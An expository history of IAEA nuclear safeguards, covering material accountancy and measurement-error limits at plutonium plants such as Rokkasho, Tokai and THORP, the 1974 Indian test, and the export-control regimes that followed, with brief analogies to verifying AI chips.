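Cameras are useful where material should stay still, as in the pools that hold spent fuel. In the standard system of the early 1980s, two film cameras in a tamper-resistant housing took pictures at short intervals. An inspector collected the film every two to three months and looked for signs that someone had moved a fuel assembly. But cameras cannot weigh material, and they may fail or lose their view. The IAEA could calculate the chance that accountancy would detect a diversion, but it conceded in 1983 that it had no satisfactory way to calculate how much seals and cameras added to that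 chance.

Seals and cameras also help the agency meet its timeliness goals, which set how soon it should detect the loss of a significant quantity. The agency based the goals on the time a government would need to turn the material into bomb parts. The standard goals in the table are from Lyman (2005), *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*.

| Material | Timeliness goal | Main way of meeting it |
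|---|---|---|
| Plutonium and highly enriched uranium, not irradiated | One month | Frequent partial inventories; seals on material not in use; inspectors on site at some larger plants |
| Plutonium and highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | Three months | Cameras and seals on storage pools |
| Low-enriched and natural uranium | One year | The yearly physical inventory |

Lyman notes that the agency may allow itself more time in countries where it has found no sign of undeclared material.

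The one-month goal for unirradiated plutonium is the hardest to meet. A full inventory every month would leave a plant almost no time to operate, and most operators would accept only one or two a year. Inspectors therefore check part of the stock between full inventories, while the plant is running. Even if they meet the goal, a well-prepared government would need only seven to ten days to turn plutonium metal into bomb parts.

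The agency's booklet treats such a sudden diversion as unlikely, arguing that a government would gain little from it. Inspectors would discover the loss by the next inventory, and the government could instead legally leave the NPT with three months' notice. This argument is only partly convincing, because the notice would also give other countries time to react. A government that wanted to finish a bomb before others could respond might prefer to cheat and gain a few weeks.

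### Material unaccounted for

When the operator finishes the physical inventory, there are two figures for the stock, one from the books and one from measurement. The difference is the material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 120 kg of plutonium, receives 60 kg and ships 50 kg. (Waste and other recorded losses would count with the shipments.) The books predict 130 kg, but the staff measure 128.5 kg:

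120 + 60 − 50 − 128.5 = 1.5 kg

A MUF of 1.5 kg can arise without anyone taking plutonium, because all four figures are measurements and each is slightly wrong. Plutonium may also have stuck to the inside of the equipment or gone into waste that is hard to measure. MUF can even be negative, when the staff find more than the books show. INFCIRC/153 therefore calls for the agency to state the MUF for each balance area along with its limits of accuracy.

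The standard error describes the typical size of a measurement's error. About two-thirds of measurements fall within one standard error of the true value, and about 95% within two. Suppose each of the four figures has a standard error of 0.5 kg and the errors are independent. The errors partly cancel, and the standard error of the MUF is the square root of 4 × 0.5², or 1 kg. If nothing were missing, measurement error alone would produce a MUF of 1.5 kg or more about 7% of the time, so this result is not very suspicious.

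A MUF of 1.5 kg is more informative about a large loss. If 8 kg had been lost, the MUF would probably be close to 8 kg. A result of 1.5 kg would be 6.5 standard errors too low, which practically never happens. If the measurements have not been falsified, inspectors can rule out the loss of a significant quantity, but not of one or two kilograms.

### How accurate the measurements have to be

The agency aims for a 90–95% chance of detecting the loss of a significant quantity, with less than a 5% chance of a false alarm. These two figures determine how accurate the measurements have to be.

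Take the false alarms first. If nothing is missing, the MUF varies around zero. With normally distributed errors, it will be more than 1.645 standard errors above zero only 5% of the time, so the agency can set its alarm at that level. Now suppose that somebody removes an amount *L*. The MUF then varies around *L*, and 95% of the time it will be higher than *L* minus 1.645 standard errors. To detect 95% of such losses, that figure must be no lower than the alarm level. Writing σ for the standard error:

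*L* − 1.645σ ≥ 1.645σ, so *L* ≥ 3.29σ

Inspectors can reliably detect a loss of 8 kg only if the standard error is at most 8 ÷ 3.29, or about 2.4 kg. At that standard error, the alarm would sound at a MUF of 4 kg, halfway between no loss and a loss of 8 kg. In the earlier example, where the standard error was 1 kg, the alarm level would be about 1.6 kg, just above the MUF of 1.5 kg. The smallest loss that inspectors could reliably detect would be 3.3 kg.

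If the standard error were 5 kg, the alarm level would be 8.2 kg, and more than half of 8 kg losses would go unnoticed. According to the IAEA's booklet, measurement error at bulk plants is around 1% of the material. If that is the standard error, it passes the 2.4 kg limit once a plant handles more than about 240 kg of plutonium between inventories, and large reprocessing plants handle far more than that.

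The agency admits that it could not derive its percentages from physics and that they are partly a matter of policy. Lyman considers them too lenient. He argues that after the attacks of September 11, 2001, people accepted more false alarms at airports in return for better security, and that plutonium deserves at least as much caution. With a standard error of 2.4 kg, raising the detection rate from 95% to 99% would raise the false alarm rate from 5% to about 17%, so the agency would have to investigate about one in six balances with no material missing. This would be expensive, but it would not usually mean accusing anyone, because the first response to an alarm is to check and measure again. The higher alarm rate would be harder to sustain politically if the investigations often ended without an answer.

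These calculations also assume that the operator has not falsified the records. If the operator in the example removes 8 kg and records shipments of 58 kg instead of 50, the closing stock is 120.5 kg and the MUF is still 120 + 60 − 58 − 120.5 = 1.5 kg. To discover the theft, inspectors must measure the shipment themselves or check the records of the plant that received it.

### Whether safeguards worked before the treaty

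Much of this system dates from the 1970s, but its method predates the NPT. The safeguards rules of 1961 to 1968 already relied on material accountancy. Bytchkov and Carlson cite a 1984 study for the US government, which found that the committee had adapted the existing system to the treaty rather than trying to replace it. The techniques in INFCIRC/153 also drew on rapid development during the 1960s.

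In 1970, before any country had an agreement under the new rules, 40 inspectors working under the older system made 172 inspections at 90 facilities in 22 countries, according to an IAEA history by Grumm, a former head of its safeguards department. Those facilities held about a tonne of plutonium, or 125 significant quantities. The inspectors' task was in one way simpler than it later became, because each agreement included a definite list of things to watch.

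But those inspectors could not draw a conclusion about a whole country, because item-specific safeguards did not give them access to other plants. If a government secretly moved spent fuel from a safeguarded reactor to a reprocessing plant closed to inspectors, the IAEA could detect the move only at the reactor. The government could also borrow plutonium from a closed store to hide a shortage during an inspection. Borrowing is still possible under comprehensive safeguards, but the store must now keep accounts and admit inspectors too, and the agency can check both places at about the same time.

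Comprehensive safeguards also let the agency match shipments with receipts throughout the country. In the example of the false shipment, the first plant claims to have sent 58 kg. If the second plant reports receiving 50 kg, the agency sees the 8 kg difference. A government that controls both plants could make the second one report 58 kg too, but that plant would then be 8 kg short at its next inventory. The government could pass the false figure on to a third plant, and so on, but eventually a plant would have to present the plutonium or invent a loss to explain its absence. The older rules allowed this matching only between plants that were both under safeguards.

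The same applies to shipments between countries. For anything above one effective kilogram, the exporting government normally notifies the agency at least two weeks before the material is packed, and inspectors may measure and seal it. The importing government reports the arrival, and inspectors may be present when the shipment is unpacked. Because both governments report the shipment, the agency can add up a country's imports and production, subtract its exports and losses, and compare the result with the stock in all its plants.

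Because a single national inventory put all of a country's material under safeguards, the agency also no longer needed to know where material came from to determine whether safeguards applied. Item-specific agreements covered material because of its origin, so the agency had to track which plutonium in a country was under safeguards and which was not. It also had rules for swapping one for the other.

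The national balance was still not quite complete. INFCIRC/153 leaves out uranium at the mining stage and lets a government withdraw material from safeguards for military uses other than explosives, such as submarine reactors. The government must promise not to make weapons from the material and tell the agency how much there is, but inspectors cannot check it until it returns to peaceful use. By 1983 no country without nuclear weapons had used this exception.

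The treaty also increased the agency's workload. After the Euratom countries and Japan ratified it in 1975 and 1976, their large nuclear industries came under the new rules. By the end of 1980 the agency had 410 facilities and about 80 tonnes of plutonium to check, and its safeguards budget had grown from about $1 million to $18 million a year. Grumm recalls that recruitment and training could not keep up for a while. Much of the growth in staff and equipment came from this extra work, so it does not show that the earlier inspections had failed.

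The NPT wasn't strictly necessary for covering a whole country, either. A 1967 treaty banning nuclear weapons in Latin America had already required safeguards on all of its members' nuclear activities. By the end of 1982, seven countries without a comprehensive agreement in force, including Argentina and Brazil, had separate agreements that together covered every significant nuclear activity the IAEA knew of there. But those countries had made no continuing promise to accept inspection of everything, and most could legally build a new plant and keep inspectors out. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa already had some plants operating with safeguards and others without.

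## Measurement error at large plutonium plants

Material accountancy is weakest for bulk material, such as liquids and powders, because inspectors have to measure it and every measurement has some error. They can count sealed fuel assemblies exactly, unless someone makes a mistake or substitutes a dummy. Inspectors would face a similar difference with AI, because they could count chips but would have to measure how much work the chips had done.

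A reprocessing plant handles plutonium in both forms. At the small Karlsruhe plant that Hagen and colleagues studied, inspectors could count the fuel assemblies that arrived and seal the containers that left, but between those two points the plutonium was in solution. To find out how much plutonium a tank held, the operators had to measure the volume of liquid and multiply it by the concentration in a sample.

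Even the opening figure is uncertain. The reactor's operator calculates, rather than measures, the plutonium in a spent fuel assembly, and the first accurate measurement comes after the plant has dissolved the fuel. Ehinger and Johnson (2009) report in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* that at Japan's Tokai reprocessing plant these calculations had a consistent bias for each type of reactor. Some plutonium also goes out with the waste, in undissolved specks of fuel or in the chopped metal tubes that held the fuel.

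### A 1% error on 8,000 kg

Japan's Rokkasho plant, which is still unfinished, is meant to reprocess 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. About 1% of that is plutonium, so the plant would separate roughly 8,000 kg a year, or 1,000 significant quantities. The IAEA expects a measurement error of about 1% at reprocessing plants. Taking this as the standard error and multiplying by 3.29, the factor that follows from the agency's detection and false alarm targets, gives the smallest loss that a yearly balance can reliably detect:

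1% × 8,000 kg = 80 kg

3.29 × 80 kg = 263 kg, or about 33 significant quantities

The agency would be very unlikely to detect the loss of a single significant quantity, which is 8 kg of plutonium. To keep false alarms to 5%, it would have to set the alarm at a MUF of about 132 kg. With 8 kg missing, the chance of an alarm would rise only from 5% to about 6%.

The Karlsruhe plant produced about 300 kg of plutonium a year. With the same 1% error, its standard error would be 3 kg, and a yearly balance could reliably detect a loss of about 10 kg, close to the IAEA's goal. At a larger plant, the same percentage error amounts to more kilograms, which makes it harder to detect the loss of enough plutonium for a bomb.

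Measuring in many batches doesn't solve the problem, because the error from a badly calibrated tank does not cancel out over the year. At Rokkasho, the builders put metal sheaths around the tubes that measure the liquid in the input tank. Tests before the plant handled any fuel showed that air was collecting under the sheaths and distorting the readings. The operator had to cut them away, at considerable cost.

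### Marvin Miller's criticism

In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued that the IAEA could not meet its own detection goal at large plutonium plants. He calculated that at Rokkasho, then being planned, a yearly balance could reliably detect only losses of 246 kg or more. This figure is slightly below 263 kg, probably because he assumed that the plant would separate less plutonium. Lyman explains that Miller thought it fair to judge safeguards by the agency's goal, partly because the agency's credibility depended on it. Miller also thought that strict international standards would push countries to keep accounts good enough to deter theft by a plant's own staff.

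The IAEA had known about the problem for years. It used a second, looser target, the "accountancy verification goal," based on what instruments could detect rather than on how much plutonium a bomb needs. Writing in the newsletter Physics and Society (1990), former IAEA official James Lovett put this target at 250 kg for a plant the size of Rokkasho. In the mid-1980s the agency decided not to tighten the target as instruments improved, because that would penalize operators who measured well. By 1991 it had dropped the target from its inspection criteria. Lyman suspects that this may have served to hide how poor the measurements were.

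### Plutonium stuck in the Tokai fuel plant

Japan opened a plant at Tokai in 1988 to make mixed-oxide fuel, a blend of plutonium and uranium oxides. The staff handled the powder in gloveboxes, which are sealed cabinets with built-in gloves. They soon noticed powder sticking to the equipment and settling in cracks. Engineers call this material holdup, and operators can't fully measure it without taking the equipment apart.

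The operator, a Japanese state company called PNC, worked with the Los Alamos laboratory on instruments that could measure the holdup from outside the gloveboxes, with an overall uncertainty of about 15%. By 1994 the plant's MUF had reached about 69 kg of plutonium, more than eight significant quantities. Even if the instruments showed all of it in the gloveboxes, that measurement would be uncertain by about 10 kg, so the IAEA could not rule out that a bomb's worth was missing.

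The agency wanted PNC to cut the gloveboxes open, but PNC resisted. The Nuclear Control Institute, an American campaign group, made the dispute public in 1994. PNC then agreed to shut the plant and clean it out. It spent $100 million removing the old gloveboxes and installing new ones, and announced in November 1996 that the MUF was below 10 kg, which could still have been more than one significant quantity.

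The accounts at Tokai showed a large gap, and the IAEA has never accused Japan of diverting the plutonium. But the gap took more than two years to resolve even after it became public, compared with the agency's goal of one month. A government that had taken 8 kg could have offered the same explanation and the same objections to opening the gloveboxes.

Other plants have had similar trouble. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) describes a French fuel plant at Cadarache. When the plant closed in 2004, its operator estimated that about 8 kg of plutonium remained in the gloveboxes. By October 2009, workers dismantling the plant had found 22 kg and expected the total to reach as much as 39 kg.

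In January 2003, the Japanese government reported that the plutonium measured at Tokai's separate reprocessing plant since 1977 was 206 kg less than reactor operators had estimated was in the fuel they sent. It later attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 12 kg to the fuel's metal tubes and 29 kg to radioactive decay, which left 59 kg unexplained. Lyman doubts that anyone could know these amounts so precisely, because plutonium in waste is hard to measure.

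### The leak at THORP

In 2005 workers at THORP, a large reprocessing plant at Sellafield in northwest England, discovered that a pipe had been leaking for months. The pipe fed one of the plant's two accountancy tanks, where the operator first measured the plutonium in dissolved fuel. About 83 cubic meters of solution had escaped, containing an estimated 19 tonnes of uranium and 190 kg of plutonium, nearly 24 significant quantities.

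The operator's safeguards staff found the first sign of the leak in the accounts. In March 2005, about eight months after the leak began, they noticed that the tanks were receiving less plutonium than the reactor operators' figures predicted. The company took another month to confirm the leak. Several of the safety instruments that might have revealed it were not working properly.

THORP was under Euratom safeguards, which had the same one-month goal as the IAEA's. Euratom's inspectors could see the operator's accounts and had some process data of their own, but there is no sign that they noticed the loss any sooner. Nobody was trying to hide this loss, whereas a thief with access to the records might have altered them to match.

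In 2001 the operator and Euratom jointly described THORP's near-real-time accountancy, a system of frequent balances, as "fully operational". Lyman calls that claim a bluff. After the leak, the operator said its accounts were meant to provide overall balances, not to follow material from hour to hour. The leak is weaker evidence against frequent balances than it looks, because the solution escaped before the plant had measured it. The loss therefore probably appeared only in the comparison with the reactor operators' estimates, and not in the balances for the rest of the plant.

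### Frequent balances

Lovett had coordinated the IAEA's research on safeguards for reprocessing. He agreed with critics that the safeguards of 1990 were not effective, but he thought they could be. He considered most of the remaining obstacles political and complained that the agency had shown little interest in the research.

Part of his answer was better measurement. Published estimates of the achievable error ranged from about 0.2% to 0.4%, and Lovett took 0.3% as a reasonable guess. Shirley Johnson, who led the IAEA's safeguards project for Rokkasho, was less optimistic. According to Kuperman and colleagues, she acknowledged in 2006 that the system would fall far short of the goal even with an error of 0.7–0.8%. The table applies these figures to a plant that separates 8,000 kg a year and draws up one balance.

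| Measurement error | Standard error | Smallest loss reliably detected | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 kg | 263 kg | 33 |
| 0.75% | 60 kg | 197 kg | 25 |
| 0.3% | 24 kg | 79 kg | 10 |
| 0.03% | 2.4 kg | 8 kg | 1 |

Even Lovett's figure is ten times too large for a yearly balance, so he also wanted operators to draw up a balance every few days. If the plant runs 50 weeks a year, about 160 kg of plutonium passes through it each week. An error of 1% on that is 1.6 kg, and 3.29 times 1.6 kg is 5.3 kg, which is less than a significant quantity.

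This calculation leaves out the plutonium inside the plant, which the operator has to measure at the start and end of every week. A full inventory takes too long for that, so Lovett proposed measuring while the plant was running. Most of the plutonium is in storage tanks between process stages, where staff can measure it, and they can estimate the rest from the concentration of the solution entering the process. He cited a calculation by Gupta and Bicking that frequent balances could detect a loss of 18 kg in one week or 24 kg spread over a year, assuming an error of 1%. He thought cutting the error to 0.3% should bring this down to 8 kg, though he admitted the relationship was not strictly proportional.

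Slow theft is harder to detect. Someone who took 160 g a week would have 8 kg after 50 weeks, but each week's loss would be a tenth of the 1.6 kg standard error. Statisticians look for slow theft by adding up the weekly MUFs and testing whether the total has started to climb faster than before. This works best if the plant has a record from a period without theft to compare with. A theft that began on the plant's first day could look like an ordinary calibration error.

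### Monitoring, seals and cameras

With continuous monitoring, inspectors look instead for movements of material that should not happen. Instruments record the level, density and temperature of the liquid in each tank, and inspectors can compare what leaves one tank with what reaches the next. At Karlsruhe, inspectors did this by hand, copying readings from the paper charts for 25 tanks. The charts belonged to the operator, but Ehinger and Johnson point out that falsifying so many of them consistently would have taken great effort.

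The material's bulk can also make it hard to remove. At the average concentration of the solution that leaked at THORP, 8 kg of plutonium would fill about 3.5 cubic meters, and the liquid would be intensely radioactive. By the end of the process, the plutonium is purer and much more compact. The Karlsruhe plant's final solution contained 30–50 g per liter, so 8 kg would fit in 160 to 270 liters. Seals and cameras therefore matter most around the finished product, where they are also easiest to use. Kuperman and colleagues argue that the middle of the plant has too many pipes, valves and pumps to seal or film them all. They think seals and cameras can usefully supplement better accounting but not replace it.

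The IAEA also relaxes some checks in countries where it has found no sign of undeclared material, because a government that diverted plutonium would need a secret plant to turn it into a bomb. Kuperman and colleagues reply that the agency is assuming it would find every secret plant and that nobody would send the plutonium abroad. Both assumptions are doubtful, especially since shaping the plutonium metal for one bomb takes much less space than producing it.

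### Safeguards at Rokkasho

Rokkasho is the most ambitious attempt to combine all these methods. The IAEA began preparing in 1987, six years before construction started. According to Ehinger and Johnson, its planners always recognized that measurement alone could not reliably detect the loss of one significant quantity. The planners added checks that the plant was operating as its owner had declared, including short-notice visits and random sampling.

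The plant has more than 50 measuring or monitoring systems and about 70 surveillance cameras. Cameras and radiation detectors track the spent fuel from the storage pools to the machines that cut it up. Other detectors count neutrons from curium in the waste, an element that also forms in reactor fuel. Inspectors use this count to estimate the plutonium in the waste, because they know the ratio of plutonium to curium in the dissolved fuel and assume it is about the same in the waste. They also used a laser scanner to record the layout of pipes inside the shielded rooms, so they could later check for changes.

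Inspectors are to check the plutonium inside the process about every ten days. They chose this schedule partly because the equipment cannot sample enough tanks at once for a thorough monthly check. The operator built scale models of the extraction columns and an evaporator to work out how much plutonium the real equipment holds while running. But Kuperman and colleagues cite a total uncertainty of 6% for one of the systems that measure plutonium inside the plant, which is much less accurate than Lovett hoped.

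The inspectors also depend on the operator more than they would like. They use its sampling system and share a laboratory with the Japanese authorities. Most of the monitoring systems originally had little or no protection against false data, and adding it later was expensive. Ehinger and Johnson conclude that the IAEA should have its own instruments wherever possible. The team that designed the safeguards attributed their success above all to open cooperation among the agency, the government and the operator. Lyman takes this as a warning that the same system would probably fail in a hostile country. Independent samples and well-protected seals would still be useful there, but an uncooperative operator could delay repairs, restrict access and dispute every discrepancy, as PNC did at Tokai.

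Miller's criticism of accountancy still holds. With the added measures, a cheating government has to defeat many instruments at once. That must make diversion riskier, but nobody can calculate by how much.

Rokkasho has not yet tested these measures in commercial operation. Its owner has postponed completion 27 times, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026). The government says the current deadline of the end of March 2027 still holds, but the prefecture's governor says completion "will definitely be delayed" again. The plant would not start cutting up and reprocessing fuel before October 2027, even on the schedule in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Rokkasho costs rise again* (2025).

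## India's 1974 nuclear test and the control of exports

On May 18, 1974, India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied, and the United States had sold India the heavy water to run it. No agreement gave the IAEA the right to inspect that plutonium, so the agency had not overlooked anything. Governments responded mainly by tightening the rules for selling nuclear equipment.

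### How India made the plutonium

Canada agreed on April 28, 1956, to give India a research reactor as part of the Colombo Plan, an aid program for Asia. Under the terms in NonPro Archive's *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), Canada would pay for the design and train the staff, India would provide the site and labor, and the reactor would be used only for peaceful purposes. CIRUS, as the reactor was called, ran at Trombay, near Bombay, from 1960 to 2010. It produced about 40 megawatts of heat, enough to make very roughly 9 kg of plutonium a year, slightly more than one significant quantity.

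CIRUS used natural uranium, which can sustain a chain reaction in heavy water but not in ordinary water. This is because heavy water, whose hydrogen is the heavier isotope deuterium, slows neutrons while absorbing few of them. A country with heavy water can therefore do without enriched fuel and the conditions that sellers attach to it. Minutes of the US Atomic Energy Commission record a decision to sell India 11 short tons of heavy water on top of 10 already authorized, or about 19 tonnes in total. India promised to use it only for research and other purposes that were peaceful.

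India then used its own reprocessing plant at Trombay to extract the plutonium from the spent fuel (National Security Archive, *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974*, 2011). *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025) attributes the lack of IAEA safeguards partly to the fact that the agency did not yet exist when the Canadian agreement was made. The agency did exist, however, by the time the reactor started.

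Canada accepted much weaker checks when it supplied fuel. Under a letter held in the National Security Archive, India's Atomic Energy Commission would keep the records, inspect itself and count the fuel elements once a year, and Canada could ask for a joint audit. The letter's promise of peaceful use covered Canadian fuel and the plutonium made from it, so plutonium made from Indian uranium was covered only by the general promise about the reactor.

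Canada also supplied India's Rajasthan power station, and in 1971 the IAEA agreed to apply safeguards there. Because the safeguards were item-specific, inspectors could check the plutonium from this station while India separated plutonium from another Canadian reactor without inspection.

### The argument for a peaceful explosion

India had promised peaceful use, and it argued that an explosion for mining or digging was peaceful. The idea was plausible at the time. American and Soviet engineers had used nuclear explosions to make large craters, and the NPT promised its members the benefits of peaceful explosions, although the nuclear-armed states would have to carry them out.

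The American government answered that a device for digging a harbor could also destroy a city. In September 1970 the State Department told its embassy in New Delhi that developing such explosives was "tantamount" to developing nuclear weapons, according to a cable in the National Security Archive. That November it sent India a formal note saying that it would not regard making an explosive with plutonium from CIRUS as a peaceful use. Right after the test, Schneider recalled this warning in *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, a State Department cable to the American ambassador.

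India had never accepted this reading and insisted on the freedom to use nuclear technology for any peaceful purpose, including explosions. According to a summary in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, State Department analysts had predicted before the test that India would call a nuclear explosive device consistent with its agreements. The suppliers knew of this loophole but had no agreed right to close it.

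The NPT forbids countries without nuclear weapons to make any nuclear explosive, whatever its purpose, but India had not joined. The IAEA's older rules might not have settled the matter either. They banned using safeguarded items for "any military purpose," and according to Grumm's IAEA history, the agency confirmed only later that this included peaceful explosives. Even so, inspectors at CIRUS would have made it much harder for India to prepare a device without other governments finding out.

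After the test, officials in Washington could not reach a "conclusive answer" about whether India had broken the American contract, according to Electricity Forum's *United States aims to set aside India reactor controversy*. An American official later told a Senate committee that CIRUS had also contained heavy water from India and a third country. Henry Kissinger, by then Secretary of State, told the Canadian foreign minister in June 1974 that American safeguards had been "lousy" too.

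### A list of equipment

The NPT already required safeguards on exports of equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making or using fissile material, but did not specify that equipment. In 1971 a group of 15 exporting countries began meeting in Vienna under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger, to draw up a list. The Zangger Committee's *History* shows that they had agreed on the list's basic terms by 1972, two years before India's test. Ten governments formally notified the IAEA on August 22, 1974, and the agency published the list on September 3.

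The IAEA's *Communication Received from Members Regarding the Export of Nuclear Material* (1974) became known as the trigger list because exporting anything on it triggers a requirement for safeguards. It covers uranium and plutonium, reactors and their main parts, heavy water, very pure graphite, fuel factories, reprocessing plants and enrichment equipment. An exporter must make sure the IAEA can inspect the fissile material that the customer makes or uses with the equipment.

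These rules would have covered both of the sales that made India's test possible. The only reactors they exempt are those designed to make no more than 100 grams of plutonium a year, far less than CIRUS could make. The limit for heavy water is 200 kg of deuterium a year, the amount in about one tonne of heavy water, and the United States had promised India 19 tonnes.

The list would not have stopped India from building its reprocessing plant with its own engineers. It covered reprocessing equipment but not technical knowledge such as plans and operating instructions. It also applied only to customers outside the NPT. France, which sold reactors and reprocessing plants, did not take part because it refused to sign the treaty or join a committee tied to it. Other exporters feared losing sales to French companies that set fewer conditions.

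### The London meetings

On March 25, 1974, eight weeks before the test, an American government committee proposed talks with other exporters of enrichment and reprocessing technology. Kissinger took up the idea because of the test, though he did not want the United States to "go charging around the world, like Don Quixote." The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) describes how he chose a small, discreet meeting over a large public conference. The United States invited Britain, Canada, France, Japan, West Germany and the Soviet Union.

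France was the hardest to persuade, and without it West Germany and Japan were unlikely to take part. French officials did not want to be outvoted or to join what looked like a cartel. Kissinger promised them that the group would decide by consensus, keep its meetings confidential and leave existing contracts alone. The seven governments first met in London in April 1975 and agreed on guidelines that November. Their group became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

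The members disagreed most about "full-scope" safeguards. Canada wanted exporters to sell only to countries that let the IAEA inspect all their nuclear plants. That would have given customers outside the treaty the same inspection duties as countries within it, and France refused to help impose those duties. Kissinger agreed with Canada's aim but did not press France, so exporters still only had to require safeguards on what they sold and what came from it.

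By 1978 the group had grown to 15 governments, which sent the guidelines to the IAEA on January 11. The agency published them in February as INFCIRC/254, *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1978). The table compares this document with the Zangger list of 1974.

| | Zangger list, 1974 | London guidelines, 1978 |
|---|---|---|
| Customers covered | Countries without nuclear weapons outside the NPT | All countries without nuclear weapons |
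| Nuclear material, reactors, heavy water, reprocessing and enrichment equipment | Yes | Yes |
| Plants that make heavy water | No | Yes |
| Technical knowledge for enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water plants | No | Yes |
| Plants of the same type that the customer builds later | No | Yes, for at least 20 years |
| Industrial goods that also have nuclear uses | No | No |
| Safeguards on all the customer's nuclear plants | No | No |

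The rule on later plants was meant to control copying. If a country bought a centrifuge plant, for example, every centrifuge plant it started up over at least the next 20 years would count as a copy and need safeguards. Exporters also agreed to use "restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology, even under safeguards. There was a good technical reason not to sell a large reprocessing plant, because inspectors could not reliably detect the loss of a bomb's worth of plutonium from one.

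Under these rules, exporters controlled the means of making fissile material as well as the material itself. But the guidelines were not a treaty, and each government applied them under its own laws. Belgium, Japan and Switzerland wrote to the IAEA that they did not yet have the laws to fully control technical knowledge.

The most damaging gap was in dual-use goods, industrial products that can also serve a nuclear program. According to Stewart, Britain learned as early as 1976 that Pakistan might be trying to buy inverters, which control the speed of electric motors. Elevators use them, but some high-frequency models can also run centrifuges. (Governments that restrict exports of AI chips also have to tell harmless buyers from dangerous ones.) The London group had discussed such goods without agreeing on controls, and it stopped meeting after September 1977. Britain restricted inverters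 itself and asked other governments one by one to do the same. By then Pakistan, which already had European centrifuge designs, had working centrifuges or was close to having them.

The group did not meet again until 1991, after the discovery of Iraq's secret program. In 1992 it adopted controls on dual-use goods and made full-scope safeguards a condition of significant new exports. France joined the NPT that year and no longer objected.

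### Canada and the US Congress

Canada reacted more strongly than the United States. It cut off nuclear cooperation with India in 1974 and announced much stricter export rules that December. India found other suppliers, and by September 1976 the Soviet Union had agreed to provide 200 tonnes of heavy water for the second Rajasthan reactor, according to a cable in the Ford Library. This time India had to accept IAEA safeguards on the use of the heavy water.

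However, export controls did not account for all of India's heavy water. The Wisconsin Project, which tracks the spread of weapons technology, compared India's needs with its production and known imports and found an unexplained gap of 68 tonnes of unsafeguarded heavy water in 1983 and 293 tonnes in 1985.

Officials in Washington at first played down the American role. Leventhal (2005), in *Cirus reactor's role in a U.S.-India nuclear agreement*, recalls an official telling him that the test was "a Canadian problem, not ours." Leventhal, who worked on nuclear export legislation in the Senate, says it took him two years to learn about the American heavy water. In 1976, a Senate committee confronted the State Department with the sale.

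In 1978, Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which made full-scope safeguards a condition of American nuclear exports to countries without nuclear weapons. This was stricter than what France had allowed in London. American companies could therefore lose orders to competitors in countries with looser rules, and the supplier countries did not agree on a common standard until 1992.

### Why three countries ratified the treaty

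South Korea and Italy ratified the NPT in the spring of 1975, and Japan did so in June 1976. O'Mahoney (2020), in *The smiling Buddha effect*, argues from declassified cables that India's test at first made ratification less likely in Italy and Japan. Opponents could now say that the treaty was failing and that their countries should keep the option of building a bomb. In June 1974 Japan's prime minister, Kakuei Tanaka, said that ratification was under serious reconsideration. The United States further weakened the case for ratification by offering reactors to Egypt and Israel, which suggested that a country could stay outside the treaty and still get American technology.

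The test also changed American policy. In 1969 President Nixon had ordered officials not to press other countries to ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Five days after the test, Kissinger asked for a review of that policy, and by August his advisers had chosen Italy and Japan as the countries most worth pressing. There was no need to press West Germany or the Netherlands, whose parliaments had approved the treaty before the test.

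Italy wanted to build more nuclear power stations after the 1973 oil crisis, and it needed foreign uranium and loans. American officials hinted that both would be harder to get if Italy stayed outside the NPT. In Rome in March 1975, Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, told the Italians that Canada would consider their request for uranium only after they ratified the treaty. Italy had asked to stay under Euratom's agreement with the IAEA without joining the NPT, but the other governments refused. Italy's prime minister, Aldo Moro, later said that suppliers had "unmistakably conditioned their deliveries" on ratification.

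Kissinger first had to undo his own advice to Japan. In January 1972 Nixon had told Prime Minister Eisaku Sato that Japan "might take its time, and thus keep any potential enemy concerned," meaning mainly China. Nixon then asked Sato to forget the remark, but in February 1973 Kissinger told Sato that this was still American policy and that he should ignore what anyone else said. Reports of the conversation spread among Japanese politicians, and opponents of the treaty used them as evidence that the United States did not want Japan to ratify it.

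A Japanese diplomat asked the Americans in September 1974 to correct this impression. In February 1975 Kissinger's deputy formally told the Japanese ambassador that Kissinger wanted Japan to ratify as soon as possible, and in September 1975 Kissinger told the Japanese government that ratification would make some American nuclear exports simpler. The London meetings also led Japanese companies to conclude that countries outside the treaty would have trouble buying nuclear technology. Japan had already won the promise of equal treatment with Euratom, so supplier pressure was only one of several reasons for its decision to ratify.

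The evidence is clearest for South Korea, where O'Mahoney finds no sign that the test itself changed anyone's mind about the treaty. Canada wrote to South Korea on January 6, 1975, that it would sell a power reactor only if South Korea ratified the treaty. South Korean ministers agreed on January 23 to recommend ratification, and by February 26 Canadian diplomats had heard that President Park Chung Hee had decided to go ahead. The US Senate resolution that delayed an American reactor loan came on March 7, after Park's reported decision, although other historians had credited Congress with the ratification. South Korea ratified on April 23 but continued its secret weapons program until December 1976. The United States, Canada and France also had to stop it from buying a reprocessing plant, as History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions* describes.

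These cases may explain why earlier statistical research found no sign that NPT members received more nuclear help than other countries. If the countries most afraid of losing supplies ratify in time, exporters never have to carry out their threats, so the threats' effect does not show up in the trade figures.

### The Chinese and Indian tests compared

China's nuclear test in 1964 and India's in 1974 both sped up work that officials had already started. American diplomats were drafting a position on a treaty two months before China's test, and the Zangger Committee had agreed on its basic terms two years before India's. The tests made senior politicians willing to give up more for a policy that their advisers already favored. Nixon and Kissinger had shown little interest in the NPT until India's test in May 1974.

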